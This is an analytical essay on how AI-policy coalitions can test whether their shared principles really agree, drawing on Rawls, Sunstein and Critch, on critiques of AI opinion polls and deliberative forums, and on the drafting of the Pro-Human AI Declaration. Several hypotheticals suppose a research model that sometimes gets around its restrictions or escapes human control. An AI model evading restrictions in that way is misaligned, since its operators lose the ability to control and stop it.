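A principle can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, partners might agree that anyone an AI system turns down for a job or a benefit should be able to appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision, which would apply even to software nobody has written yet. A principle is harder to agree on than a policy, because every partner has to accept it even where the result is inconvenient and defend it to its own board and members. It is also easier to fake, because a sentence can sound like a principle without committing anyone to anything.

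A full account of the good would explain what work, family, freedom and worship are for, so it could in theory settle any trade-off between them. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that a free society would never agree on one, because people who are free to think will go on disagreeing about the meaning of life, and only an oppressive state could hold them to a single view. A coalition can't force its members to agree, so those who disagreed would leave until only people who had agreed from the start remained.

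How deeply partners agree is different from how precisely they agree. Two groups can agree on every word of a bill for entirely different reasons. They can also feel that they share a profound belief about humanity but find that they can't use it to settle any practical question.

### Agreeing on the rule without the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the title phrase for cases where people agree on what to do but disagree about why. He observed that people in legal disputes try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

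Suppose three judges hear the case of a worker whose employer fired her for trying to organise a union, which American law has forbidden since 1935. One judge believes workers should have a say at work, another wants to prevent strikes, and the third dislikes unions but thinks courts should apply the laws Congress passes. If they first had to agree on whether freedom of association outranks an owner's right to run a business, they might never reach a judgment. But they can agree that this firing was illegal, on the narrow ground that an employer may not punish a worker for organising. That ground also applies when an employer demotes a worker for organising, but it doesn't settle whether Congress should extend the law to people who drive for an app.

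Sunstein sees this as more than a convenience, because it lets people with different beliefs live together and respect each other. His later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes a second form of incomplete agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" without agreeing on what it requires. Such phrases make it possible to write constitutions.

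A coalition's common statement often looks like a small constitution, but the partners have more reason than a constitution's framers to agree on particulars. When Americans disagree about what freedom of speech requires, a court decides, and the losers usually obey. If a coalition's partners read an abstract phrase differently, nobody has the authority to say which reading is right.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They saw researchers dividing into those concerned with near-term problems, such as biased software, and those concerned with the long-term effects of much more capable systems. The two groups disagree partly about evidence. They differ on how probable a danger must be before it justifies drastic action, and on whether the faults of today's systems are small previews of faults in later ones.

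Stix and Maas give more weight to two practical disagreements. One is whether near-term problems have lasting consequences. Someone who expects larger changes to outweigh these problems has a reason to neglect them, but Stix and Maas reply that harms such as surveillance and job losses also affect how well a society can cope with more dangerous AI later. The other is whether anyone can write useful rules now for future systems that may work quite differently from today's. They think few people firmly hold the sceptical view, and that current rules may stay relevant for longer than sceptics assume. They say much less about differences in values, which would probably matter more in a coalition of unions and churches than among researchers.

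Their proposal is to set a disagreement aside when it looks impossible to resolve soon and a shared problem is urgent. They suggest four areas where this could work:

- **Publication of research that people could misuse.** Some researchers fear crime and misinformation now, and others fear the open development of very advanced AI later.
- **Military uses of AI.** Activists and lawyers from both groups had already campaigned together for international rules.
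- **Disinformation.** A society needs reliable information whether its problem is this year's election or a future emergency.
- **Systems that steer people's behaviour without their knowledge.** One group objects to commercial surveillance, while the other fears that a generation could use such systems to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas cite the history of other technologies as evidence that unity helps. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, biologists worried about genetic engineering met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for their research. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems remained in close agreement on specific policies, won over officials, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three chosen cases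 can't show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume a united group has more influence. All three cases also concern experts, whom officials consult for their knowledge, while a union's influence comes from its members, whom it keeps whether or not it agrees with other groups.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several limits of their idea. An agreement between partners who have never compared their reasons is brittle, because they cannot tell which new development will divide them. It is also a stopgap. Groups that rush to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. Calling for quick agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

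The last warning from Stix and Maas matters most for a coalition. Partners may mistake agreement on a vague principle for agreement on a policy. Stix and Maas contrast a real policy, a certification scheme that names its safety tests, with the statement that developers should ensure "responsible AI development", which could mean anything. If partners agree only on the vague statement, they stop discussing their differences without getting a policy.

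The four proposed areas are closer to subjects than to policies. Partners could agree to fight disinformation but disagree about the NO FAKES Act, because actors want its takedown requirements and civil liberties groups fear them. Arnold and Toner's 2024 list is more useful here because it names measures such as audits and a public system for tracking incidents.

### Agreement that survives a change in power

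Rawls asked how a free country can stay united when its citizens will never share one religion or philosophy. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposing outlooks support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. In his main example, religious believers support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration. Followers of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill support them because they value autonomy or individuality. Other citizens have no wider theory and just think these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

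This resembles the judges' agreement in the union case, since people's deepest reasons differ in both. But Rawls requires citizens to agree on principles for all their main institutions, while the judges had to agree on only one firing. Each citizen must also believe the principles are right, not just useful for now.

Rawls explains why that belief matters by comparing an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that suits both sides. Two hostile states may keep a treaty because neither would gain by breaking it, but either may break it when conditions change. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should defend the true faith and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win. Rawls's test is therefore whether a group would still support the principle if that group became dominant.

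A test of this kind is coming in American AI politics. A progressive group that joined conservatives in 2025 to defend the states' freedom to regulate AI may have done so only because Republicans controlled Congress. In that case, it may find a federal ceiling attractive in January, when Democrats take over and could write strong rules into it. If the group instead believes that states should be free to protect their residents, it will oppose the ceiling whoever writes it. In 2025, nobody could have told which motive the group had by watching it campaign.

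Rawls also doubted that utilitarians, who judge everything by its effect on total welfare, would reliably support basic liberties, since restricting some people's freedom might occasionally increase the total. A coalition has a similar problem with a partner whose only reason for wanting people to control AI is to avoid disaster. If researchers showed that a system was safe, that partner would have no reason left to keep people in charge, while a partner that regards self-government as part of a good life would still have one.

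Even a sincere agreement on principles is "worthless", in Rawls's word, unless people also agree on how to apply them and how to weigh evidence. Partners might all accept that no company should release a model likely to escape human control, but that would not help them much if they disagreed about how likely a particular model was to escape. They could agree in advance to accept the findings of one outside tester.

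Few coalitions could meet Rawls's full standard, and they probably don't need to. In *Justice as fairness*, Rawls (2001) calls principles "political in the wrong way" if they are designed as a workable compromise between existing interests. A common statement is nearly always such a compromise, because existing organisations have to sign it. But Rawls was writing about states, which people enter by birth and which can force them to obey, whereas organisations join a coalition voluntarily and can leave it. A temporary compromise may serve them well for one session of Congress, as long as they know which principles they have agreed to only temporarily.

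### When one word means several things

Partners can also believe they agree when they do not. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the result a conflationary alliance, meaning one held together by a word that its members unknowingly understand differently. The idea, described in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (Critch, 2023), came from informal conversations between 2008 and 2018, in which Critch asked dozens of people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Each conversation lasted one to three hours. The roughly thirty that Critch remembers produced seventeen different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose and an awareness of where one's limbs are. No answer came from more than about three people. Yet nearly everyone said that what they had described was valuable, and over 80% seemed surprised by the other answers.

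A claim such as "conscious beings deserve protection" can attract people who want to protect different things. In Critch's account, their alliance grows because of this confusion about what "conscious" means, and a clear definition would split it into smaller groups. Members therefore have a reason to resist defining the word, though they may do so out of habit, and alliances that resist tend to last longer.

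Critch's evidence is weak because the results come from memory, with few notes, and the method may have exaggerated the differences. When people answered "awareness" or "experience", Critch pressed them to describe the inner workings. But those broad words may have been what they had in common, just as one person can describe a car by its engine and another by its wheels and both mean the same vehicle. Different definitions are weak evidence that people mean different things. Disagreement over whether the word applies to a lobster would be stronger evidence.

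Critch suggests that "safety" may be another such word but does not argue the point. Gage's record of how the American factions use the word gives some support. If Congress set up an AI safety office with enough money to examine twenty products in its first year, the catastrophic-risk advocates would expect it to start with frontier models, the parents with companion chatbots, and the civil rights groups with hiring software. Although they could all have campaigned for the office in good faith, most of them would feel cheated by its first list of products.

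The word "beneficial" is also too broad to exclude anyone. OpenAI has long described its mission as ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, so a coalition for beneficial AI could hardly refuse the companies it wants to regulate. The word also doesn't specify whose benefit counts. A cheap translation system, for example, helps a patient who can't speak her doctor's language but takes work from the interpreter.

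In September, the Future of Life Institute gathered its allies under the name "pro-human", which leaves unclear what they oppose. Catastrophic-risk advocates may see the opponent as machines that escape control, while left-wing populists may see it as the people who own the machines. A church may see it as a way of thinking that treats people as data. These groups might well disagree about a talking robot that keeps a housebound widow company. Those who signed the declaration behind the name can at least refer to its principles.

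### What happened to "sustainable development"

Environmentalists have decades of experience with a phrase of this sort. At the first UN conference on the environment, in Stockholm in 1972, poorer countries feared that limits on pollution would keep them poor. In the 1980s the UN set up a commission on environment and development under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Its 1987 report popularised "sustainable development", defined as development that meets people's needs now and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. In the same report, the commission called for world industrial activity to grow five- to tenfold over the next century, which horrified many environmentalists.

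In *Sustainability as a “magic concept”*, Tøllefsen (2021) argues that the vagueness was deliberate, part of the bargain that let supporters of growth and supporters of conservation sign the same document. Tøllefsen borrows the term "magic concept" from public administration scholars Christopher Pollitt and Peter Hupe. It describes a word that is broad, hard to oppose, fashionable around the world, and suggestive of a consensus in which conflicts of interest disappear.

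In *Squaring the circle?*, Robinson (2004) makes the best case for leaving "sustainable development" vague. Diplomats often leave a key term undefined so that negotiations can continue, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. An exact definition in 1987 would have shut out everyone who disagreed with it. Robinson thinks it was sensible to let definitions emerge as people tried to put the idea into practice.

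Robinson also thinks hypocrisy had some good effects. Companies began calling their products green, critics asked how anyone could check, and an industry of standards and certificates developed in response. The chemical and forestry industries led the way. Companies found that a certificate was worth more if the process was open and environmental groups took part, so some ended up working with organisations they had fought for decades.

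The case against the phrase "sustainable development" is that its most powerful users decided what it meant. Governments and businesses adopted it quickly, and many environmentalists saw them use it to defend ordinary economic growth. Campaigners and academics began to prefer "sustainability", which at least dropped the word "development". Tøllefsen quotes the historian Gilbert Rist, who dismissed the original phrase as an oxymoron vague enough to allow incompatible interpretations. Two decades after the report, Connelly (2007) still found no general agreement on which goals counted as sustainable development.

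Tøllefsen gives an example of two opposing plans that could both be called sustainable. The drug lord Pablo Escobar left four hippopotamuses on his Colombian estate when he died in 1993. They escaped, and by 2021 they had about a hundred descendants. Some conservationists want to remove the hippos because they foul lakes and trample crops, but local people earn money from the tourists who come to see them. Some ecologists now argue that the hippos should stay because they fill the ecological role of large animals that disappeared after humans arrived more than 12,000 years ago. The conservationists want to preserve the countryside as it is, while these ecologists want to restore it to what it was before people came.

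Robinson's certificates are real progress, but they support the case for precision as much as the case for vagueness. The phrase "sustainable development" brought people together, and the useful work began when they wrote down what a forester had to do. No one can know whether they would have met without the phrase. It also took most of two decades to get from the Brundtland report to the standards Robinson describes. Advocates who expect AI to change greatly in two or three years cannot count on having that long, and companies would be free to define good AI in the meantime.

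Constructive ambiguity still differs from a conflationary alliance because the diplomats know they disagree and have chosen to leave the question for later, so they are unlikely to feel betrayed when it comes up again. Members of a conflationary alliance discover their disagreement when they face their first hard decision.

### One sentence and three decisions

A short example shows how this could happen to an AI coalition. A union, a church group and a catastrophic-risk group all sign the sentence "AI should serve people, not replace them". Each is sincere. Over the next year they have to take a position on three decisions, and they would probably answer like this:

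| Decision | Union | Church group | Catastrophic-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school gives pupils an AI tutor for evening homework and keeps all its staff | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A company puts robots in a warehouse and dismisses 400 of its 500 workers | Oppose | Accept only if the company provides for the workers | No objection |
| A laboratory uses a research model that finds promising drugs but sometimes gets around its restrictions | No objection | Accept, for the sake of the sick | Oppose |

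The sentence works for the tutor. The pupils get help, nobody loses a job, and each partner could have predicted what the others would say. But if the school replaced its teaching assistants with the tutor, the partners would divide as they do over the warehouse.

In the warehouse case, the partners mean different things by "replace". The union means that a machine takes a worker's job. The catastrophic-risk group means that machines take humanity's place in running the world, and a robot that moves boxes does not threaten humanity's place. "People" is also unclear. Customers pay less and the remaining workers suffer fewer back injuries, so the robots serve some people but harm 400 others. The church group may believe both that work gives people dignity and that nobody should have to ruin their health by lifting boxes. It can't choose between these beliefs without knowing what happens to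 the workers afterwards.

The research model is hard to judge because "serve" can mean either to help or to obey, and the model helps patients but does not reliably obey the scientists. The catastrophic-risk group will think the sentence clearly rules out using it, while the others will think a cure for cancer is the best service AI could offer. The sentence also doesn't specify how much danger a cure would justify.

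The partners could fix the research case fairly easily by agreeing that no company should put a research model to work until an outside tester has confirmed that its operators can stop it. The union could accept this because it wants workers to be able to stop any machine, and the church group because it believes that people must answer for what machines do. The catastrophic-risk group wants the rule to prevent an escape. They would then support the same rule for different reasons, as the judges did.

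The warehouse case is harder because the partners want different things. A rule that employers must negotiate with workers before automating their jobs might still suit all three. The catastrophic-risk group would give up little by supporting it, and the church group would get the families heard. The union would have to accept that some negotiations will end in automation. If it can't, the partners will have learned, before any legislator asks, that they have no common position on automation.

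### A test by cases

The example suggests that any phrase in a common statement is specific enough if the signatories, asked separately, give the same answers on the cases they expect to face. Asking them for definitions would be less reliable because people can define a word differently and still apply it the same way, as Critch's interviews show. People can also repeat the same definition but apply it differently, as the two sides in the hippo dispute could with Brundtland's.

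To run the test, each partner would contribute a few decisions that it expects in the next year or two, and someone would write a paragraph on each with the relevant facts. The people who speak for each organisation would then answer alone and in writing. They should say whether the phrase requires the coalition to support the proposal, requires it to oppose the proposal, or leaves each partner free to decide, even if they would prefer a different answer.

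"Leaves each partner free" is a good answer to a case if everyone gives it, because the partners then know they can act independently. But a phrase that gets this answer on every case commits them to nothing. "Responsible AI development" might be such a phrase. The partners therefore need some cases on which they all say "support" or all say "oppose", including at least one where the result is unwelcome to somebody.

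It also helps to compare answers on more than a few cases. If three partners picked from three answers at random, they would all match on about one case in nine, so a match or two is weak evidence that they agree. A dozen cases would take each partner perhaps an afternoon. The partners should also predict each other's answers. If their answers differ but their predictions are right, they know about the disagreement and can choose to leave it open. If their predictions are wrong too, their shared wording has kept them from noticing a disagreement.

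The partners can add Rawls's question by answering some of the cases twice, the second time assuming their own side has the votes to get everything it wants. A group that changes its answer supports the phrase as a truce. This is weaker evidence than the rest of the test, because people may not answer honestly or even know how they would behave.

Some alliances exist only because nobody has asked what the words mean, and Critch's account makes clear that the test will break them up. A coalition that wants to stop one bill would lose partners for no benefit, so it should probably not ask. A coalition that wants to negotiate its own bill will face the question anyway, with a committee deadline and lobbyists watching for disagreements.

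Passing the test is little evidence that partners will agree on cases nobody foresaw, which is the brittleness Stix and Maas warned of. Partners would need to repeat the test when a new kind of product appears or an election changes who holds power. For a case that keeps dividing them, they can write down that the coalition takes no position. The union could then picket the warehouse while the catastrophic-risk group ignored it, and neither could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

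## Finding out what people want from AI

In a February 2026 poll, 80% of likely American voters chose a statement that begins "AI should serve people, not replace them." A coalition could truthfully cite the poll to tell a senator that the public likes its goal. But a union, a church group and a catastrophic-risk group could still disagree about how that sentence applies to a warehouse, and the coalition wouldn't learn from the poll what the public wants done there.

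What a coalition may claim also depends on whom it asked. A union that has balloted its members can speak for them, but not for the warehouse's customers or for people looking for a first job. To say "Americans want this", advocates need answers from a sample that resembles the country. The usual methods support different claims:

| | Poll | Deliberation | Online consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A sample that resembles the population | A similar sample, after study and discussion | Anyone who hears of it and wants to take part |
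| What they answer | Fixed questions, in minutes | The same fixed questions, before and after | Open questions, in their own words |
| Main expense | Reaching the sample | Briefings, experts, participants' time and a control group | Publicity, and sorting the comments |
| What it can show | How many people hold a view now | What people might think if they knew more | Which concerns exist, but not how common they are |

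### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The 80% figure comes from an online survey of 1,004 likely voters that the Future of Life Institute ran on 19 and 20 February to accompany its declaration of principles. The institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the questions and results. Respondents read pairs of statements and said which one in each pair they agreed with more. In the pair that summed up the whole debate, 80% chose Statement A, 10% chose Statement B and 10% were unsure.

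Statement A said that people should stay in charge of powerful systems, that society should protect children and prevent concentrated power, that privacy rights matter, and that companies should answer for harm. Statement B began "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems" and also called for low barriers, narrow liability and letting the market decide what works. Statement A mentioned no downsides, and Statement B mentioned "the benefits AI could bring" without the specific examples an industry lobbyist would have included. Respondents therefore did not have to weigh privacy rights against an earlier cancer diagnosis or a lead over China.

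Each statement also combined several positions, so a voter who wanted children protected but liability kept narrow had to decide which mattered more. The result doesn't show how many voters were in that position. The institute's combined statement got more support than any of its parts had in the earlier pairs, which covered human control (77% for the institute's side), relationships and children (73%), personal freedom (73%), liability (72%) and concentrated power (69%). Perhaps it offered every voter something to like, or perhaps five rounds of similar arguments had taught people which answers went together. The institute's view was also Statement A every time, and people who fill in written surveys tend to favour the first option they read.

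The institute then asked people to rate its principles one at a time, without offering alternatives. 69% agreed that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and 24% were unsure. Some of the later answers look careless. Only 1% strongly disagreed with an early principle that powerful systems need a way to shut them down, but 8% strongly disagreed with a later one that companies must not exploit children. Hardly anyone can believe that companies should be allowed to exploit children, so some respondents had probably stopped reading or misread the "must not". Errors on that scale would not overturn a result of 80%, but they are nearly as large as the 10% who chose fast development, so real support for Statement B could be even lower.

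The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls the eight-to-one margin "a clear public mandate" and reports that 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose Statement A. The poll is good evidence that few voters in either party like the industry's position as its critics describe it, but it is not a mandate for any particular law.

### What independent pollsters found

A poll worded differently from the institute's also found strong support for human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on this September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Its respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, which is more reliable than an open online panel. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports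 that about eight in ten of the respondents rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important for the government. Nearly as many gave that rating to protecting workers, about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

Opinion on the speed of AI development is less lopsided than eight to one. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, a margin of less than two to one. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a Pew Research Center report on a survey from the same week as the institute's, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 21% thought the pace was right or too slow, and 16% were unsure. These questions differ from the institute's, since someone can be happy with the pace and still want rules. But an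 advocate who told a senator that only one voter in ten is comfortable with the speed of AI would be understating the share by at least half.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters chose careful AI development even when the alternative was rapid development to stay ahead of China. The same voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. So a coalition can cite public support for careful development, but not for or against a federal law that overrides state ones.

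Advocacy groups can also write fairer questions than the institute did. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll from the AI Policy Institute, paired most options with the strongest objection to them and tried several framings. It reports that the option requiring safeguards won all six forced choices among 1,007 likely voters, including those against no regulation and against a ban. This is better evidence than the February poll, though the AI Policy Institute still wrote the losing options, and its version of "no regulation" left all responsibility with users. Sponsors with other aims also get results that suit them. FIRE (2026), the free speech group that objects to redesigning chatbots by law, found strong support for its own principle.

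### Questions that name a cost

Few of these polls asked people to make trade-offs. NBC News came closer by asking voters to weigh AI's benefits against its costs, and 57% said the costs outweigh the benefits, while 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). But this question measured only their overall judgment, and a coalition needs to know which benefits people would give up for which protections.

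Stating a price can sharply reduce support in a poll. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 lowered support by 14 points and the next $45 by only another 11, so most of the drop came from naming any price at all. Support for safety rules might well fall in the same way if a pollster said that testing would delay a useful product or raise its price, but we can't tell from the February poll by how much.

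Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a person. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. This is strong evidence that people want a human involved, but the combined option let most of them avoid choosing between the two. Quinnipiac could have made the question harder by telling people that the human sometimes overrules the AI wrongly, and asking how many missed tumours would be too many.

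People can also be hopeful and worried about AI at the same time, and a question that makes them choose between the two hides this. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. More people expected this use of AI to make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). A coalition with a positive goal could build on these hopes, which the question about fast or controlled development would not have revealed.

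### Deliberation among people chosen to represent the public

Most people have never had a reason to think about developer liability, and they answer a pollster in seconds. In the 1980s, James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think after studying a subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes how organisers survey a random, representative sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then ask the same questions again. Participants often learn a good deal, and the average opinion often changes substantially.

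The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a public deliberation on AI rules in October 2025. Its page *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. They discussed proposals from Colorado's law on predictive algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The subjects included consumers' rights and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop these algorithms and those that use them.

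The lab compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. A control group helps separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. If, for example, support for a right to appeal to a human rose from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 65% in the control group, the discussions would account for seven of the twelve points. Such effects are hard to detect in small groups. In a single survey, chance could easily produce a gap between participants and controls of nine points nationally and 18 points in Colorado. Asking the same people twice helps, but the lab could probably detect only large changes in Colorado.

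An earlier and larger forum better shows who changes their mind. In 2023 the lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, with another 1,108 as controls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports some large changes of opinion. People who did not use chatbots were much less willing than users to let them be offensive, but such differences generally shrank after the discussions because the two groups moved towards each other.

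*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of Stanford deliberations, found that the support people voiced during a discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but novel arguments did not strengthen it. This suggests that reasons influenced participants, though they may also have conformed to the views of others in the group.

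A deliberative poll is more useful to a coalition for choosing a goal than for lobbying. It can show whether parents still want age checks after hearing about leaked identity documents, and whether privacy campaigners change position after hearing from parents. But senators answer to voters who did not attend and may still hold the views that participants gave up.

Whoever funds a consultation also chooses its subject. In November 2025 the same lab ran a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States, for a group of companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Those questions left little room for the view that companies should not build agents. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that joined the effort,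 also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations that address harder choices, much closer to the ones a coalition has to make. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the announcement of a round on agents, raises the question of how to trade off convenience, privacy, speed, effectiveness and oversight.

Some political theorists want deliberation to do more than inform decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Its independence would give companies less control over the questions. But someone would still have to choose the experts and write the briefings, and laboratories would not have to follow the result.

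A cheaper compromise is to explain an issue to people in an ordinary survey before asking their opinion, as the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports strong support in both parties for three rules on software that makes life-changing decisions and two on deepfakes. Respondents could not question experts or hear from one another, but the survey reached 1,202 adults, about six times as many as Stanford's national sample in October.

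### Large online consultations

From 7 May to 2 July 2026, California invited every resident to answer questions about AI and work. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part through surveys and live discussions. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, the office chose discussion participants by lottery from people who had already volunteered. The lottery kept organisers from hand-picking participants, but it couldn't reach people who never signed up. About one Californian in 14,000 took part, and those who did probably care more about AI than their neighbours.

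The governor's announcement, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), names three themes that "drew the strongest support": making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The participants were volunteers, so their views can't be assumed to represent those of Californians in general. The California Office of Data and Innovation was more careful after an earlier consultation with public employees, dropping its rankings because the data could not support them.

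The consultation's questionnaire was about work and the economy, yet participants put energy and water among their main concerns, which a poll on jobs would have missed. A coalition could use a consultation like this to find out what to ask, and then a poll to learn how many people agree.

Software can also look for agreement among thousands of comments. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) had Americans write and rate statements about how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The system favoured statements with support across groups over those with the most support overall. For example, if 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans liked one statement, and 60% of each party liked another, such a method would choose the second, even though the first would have a higher average (65%) with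 parties of equal size. A language model then turned the selected statements into draft policies, which experts and the public revised. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 people, and 75% to 81% supported the results. A coalition could afford that, but it would have to watch for winning statements too vague to decide anything.

### Three popular principles that cannot all be met

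Suppose a coalition asks 100 voters about three principles for companion chatbots:

1. Children must not be able to use them.
2. Adults who want one should be able to have one.
3. Nobody should have to prove their age to use a chatbot.

Keeping out only the children requires age checks, so no law can meet all three. Each of these voters understands this and supports only two:

| Voters | No children | Adults may use them | No age checks | The law they want |
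|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | No | Age checks |
| 33 | Yes | No | Yes | A ban for everyone |
| 33 | No | Yes | Yes | Leave it to parents |
| **Total in favour** | **67** | **67** | **66** | |

About two-thirds of voters support each of the three principles, but no more than 34 percent support any of the three laws. A coalition could put all three principles in its statement and honestly describe each as popular. But to learn which bill to support, it would have to ask people which principle they would give up first.

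Poll totals can suggest that respondents have overlooked a conflict between principles. If each voter supports at most two of three incompatible principles, the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200. If a poll finds 80% support for each, the total is 240, so at least 40% of respondents endorsed all three. They probably haven't noticed the conflict, and their answers may change when a campaign against the bill points it out.

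Real polls contain milder versions of this. Public Citizen (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. The two views are compatible, but money for retraining could compete with money for inspectors. In the February poll, 69% strongly agreed that people must be able to shut powerful systems down, while only 41% strongly agreed that society should share AI's benefits broadly. These figures can't substitute for a ranking, because an off-switch is easier to picture than a fair economy, and strong agreement with one principle doesn't show what a voter would give up for it.

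### What a majority cannot decide for a minority

Many of AI's harms fall on minorities too small to win a national vote. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the risks especially acute for groups such as Black and minority ethnic people. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners and cameras that scan faces in public without consent. Suppose a city's cameras wrongly flag one in 1,000 white residents and one in 100 Black residents each year. If nine-tenths of the city is white, most voters may never know anyone who was wrongly flagged. A poll could easily show that they are satisfied with the cameras, but that wouldn't justify the harm to people the police stop for someone else's crime.

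National polls also measure small groups' opinions imprecisely. About 11% of the institute's weighted sample was black, or roughly 110 people. The margin of error for a group that size is at least nine points, and closer to 14 if weighting adds as much uncertainty there as it does in the whole sample. Asian Americans made up 4%, far too few to report separately. Advocates can pay for extra interviews with the groups most at risk, but more precise numbers don't determine what those groups are owed. Even if 70% of viewers enjoyed films that used an actor's face without permission, the actor would have just as strong a claim to be asked.

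A coalition that includes civil rights groups or performers should therefore directly consult the people affected, and give them more say on the issues that affect them than their share of the population alone would give them. When it claims a right for them, such as the right to appeal a machine's decision, it should give reasons for that right and use polls only to judge how hard the campaign will be.

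## Drafting the common statement

After a coalition has consulted the people it speaks for, someone has to draft a statement of its aims that all the partners will sign. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March 2026, is a useful case because several participants have described how they reached agreement. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) reported for The Verge on how church leaders, union officials, progressive organisers and MAGA commentators came to back the same text.

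### How the institute put the declaration together

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, sent out the invitations. He had already tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan, and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers told Nguyen that her union had been talking to Tegmark for months. Weingarten helped draft the text but couldn't attend the main meeting. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several in-person workshops on the text. About 90 guests then gathered at a Marriott in New Orleans to ratify it. Nguyen puts this meeting in early January, but the declaration is dated 26 to 28 January.

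None of the guests knew who else was coming until they arrived. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who attended. Keeping the guest list secret made it harder for people to stay away because of who else was invited, and the rule let a pastor try agreeing with a socialist without being publicly identified. The rule also prevents outsiders from finding out who objected to what.

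The organisers' agenda shaped the result. In *Keep the Future Human*, an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson says the questions for discussion were whether AI would concentrate or spread wealth and power, whether it would improve or erode human dignity, and how it would affect personal freedom and privacy. These closely match three of the declaration's five headings. A fourth, on keeping humans in charge, matches the opening talk by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, who warned that superintelligence would absorb power instead of giving it to people.

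The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies come to dominate such meetings through their size and money. The institute had invited industry to an earlier meeting, held in 2017 at Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975. The 2017 meeting drew more than 100 leading figures in technology and produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the principles, and all three now lead companies racing to build more powerful systems.

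Leaving the companies out made agreement easier, since few participants would bear the burden of complying with the rules. It also meant that fewer people could point out which rules would be hard to follow. A company engineer might have asked, for example, how an open model can have an off-switch once thousands of people have copied it.

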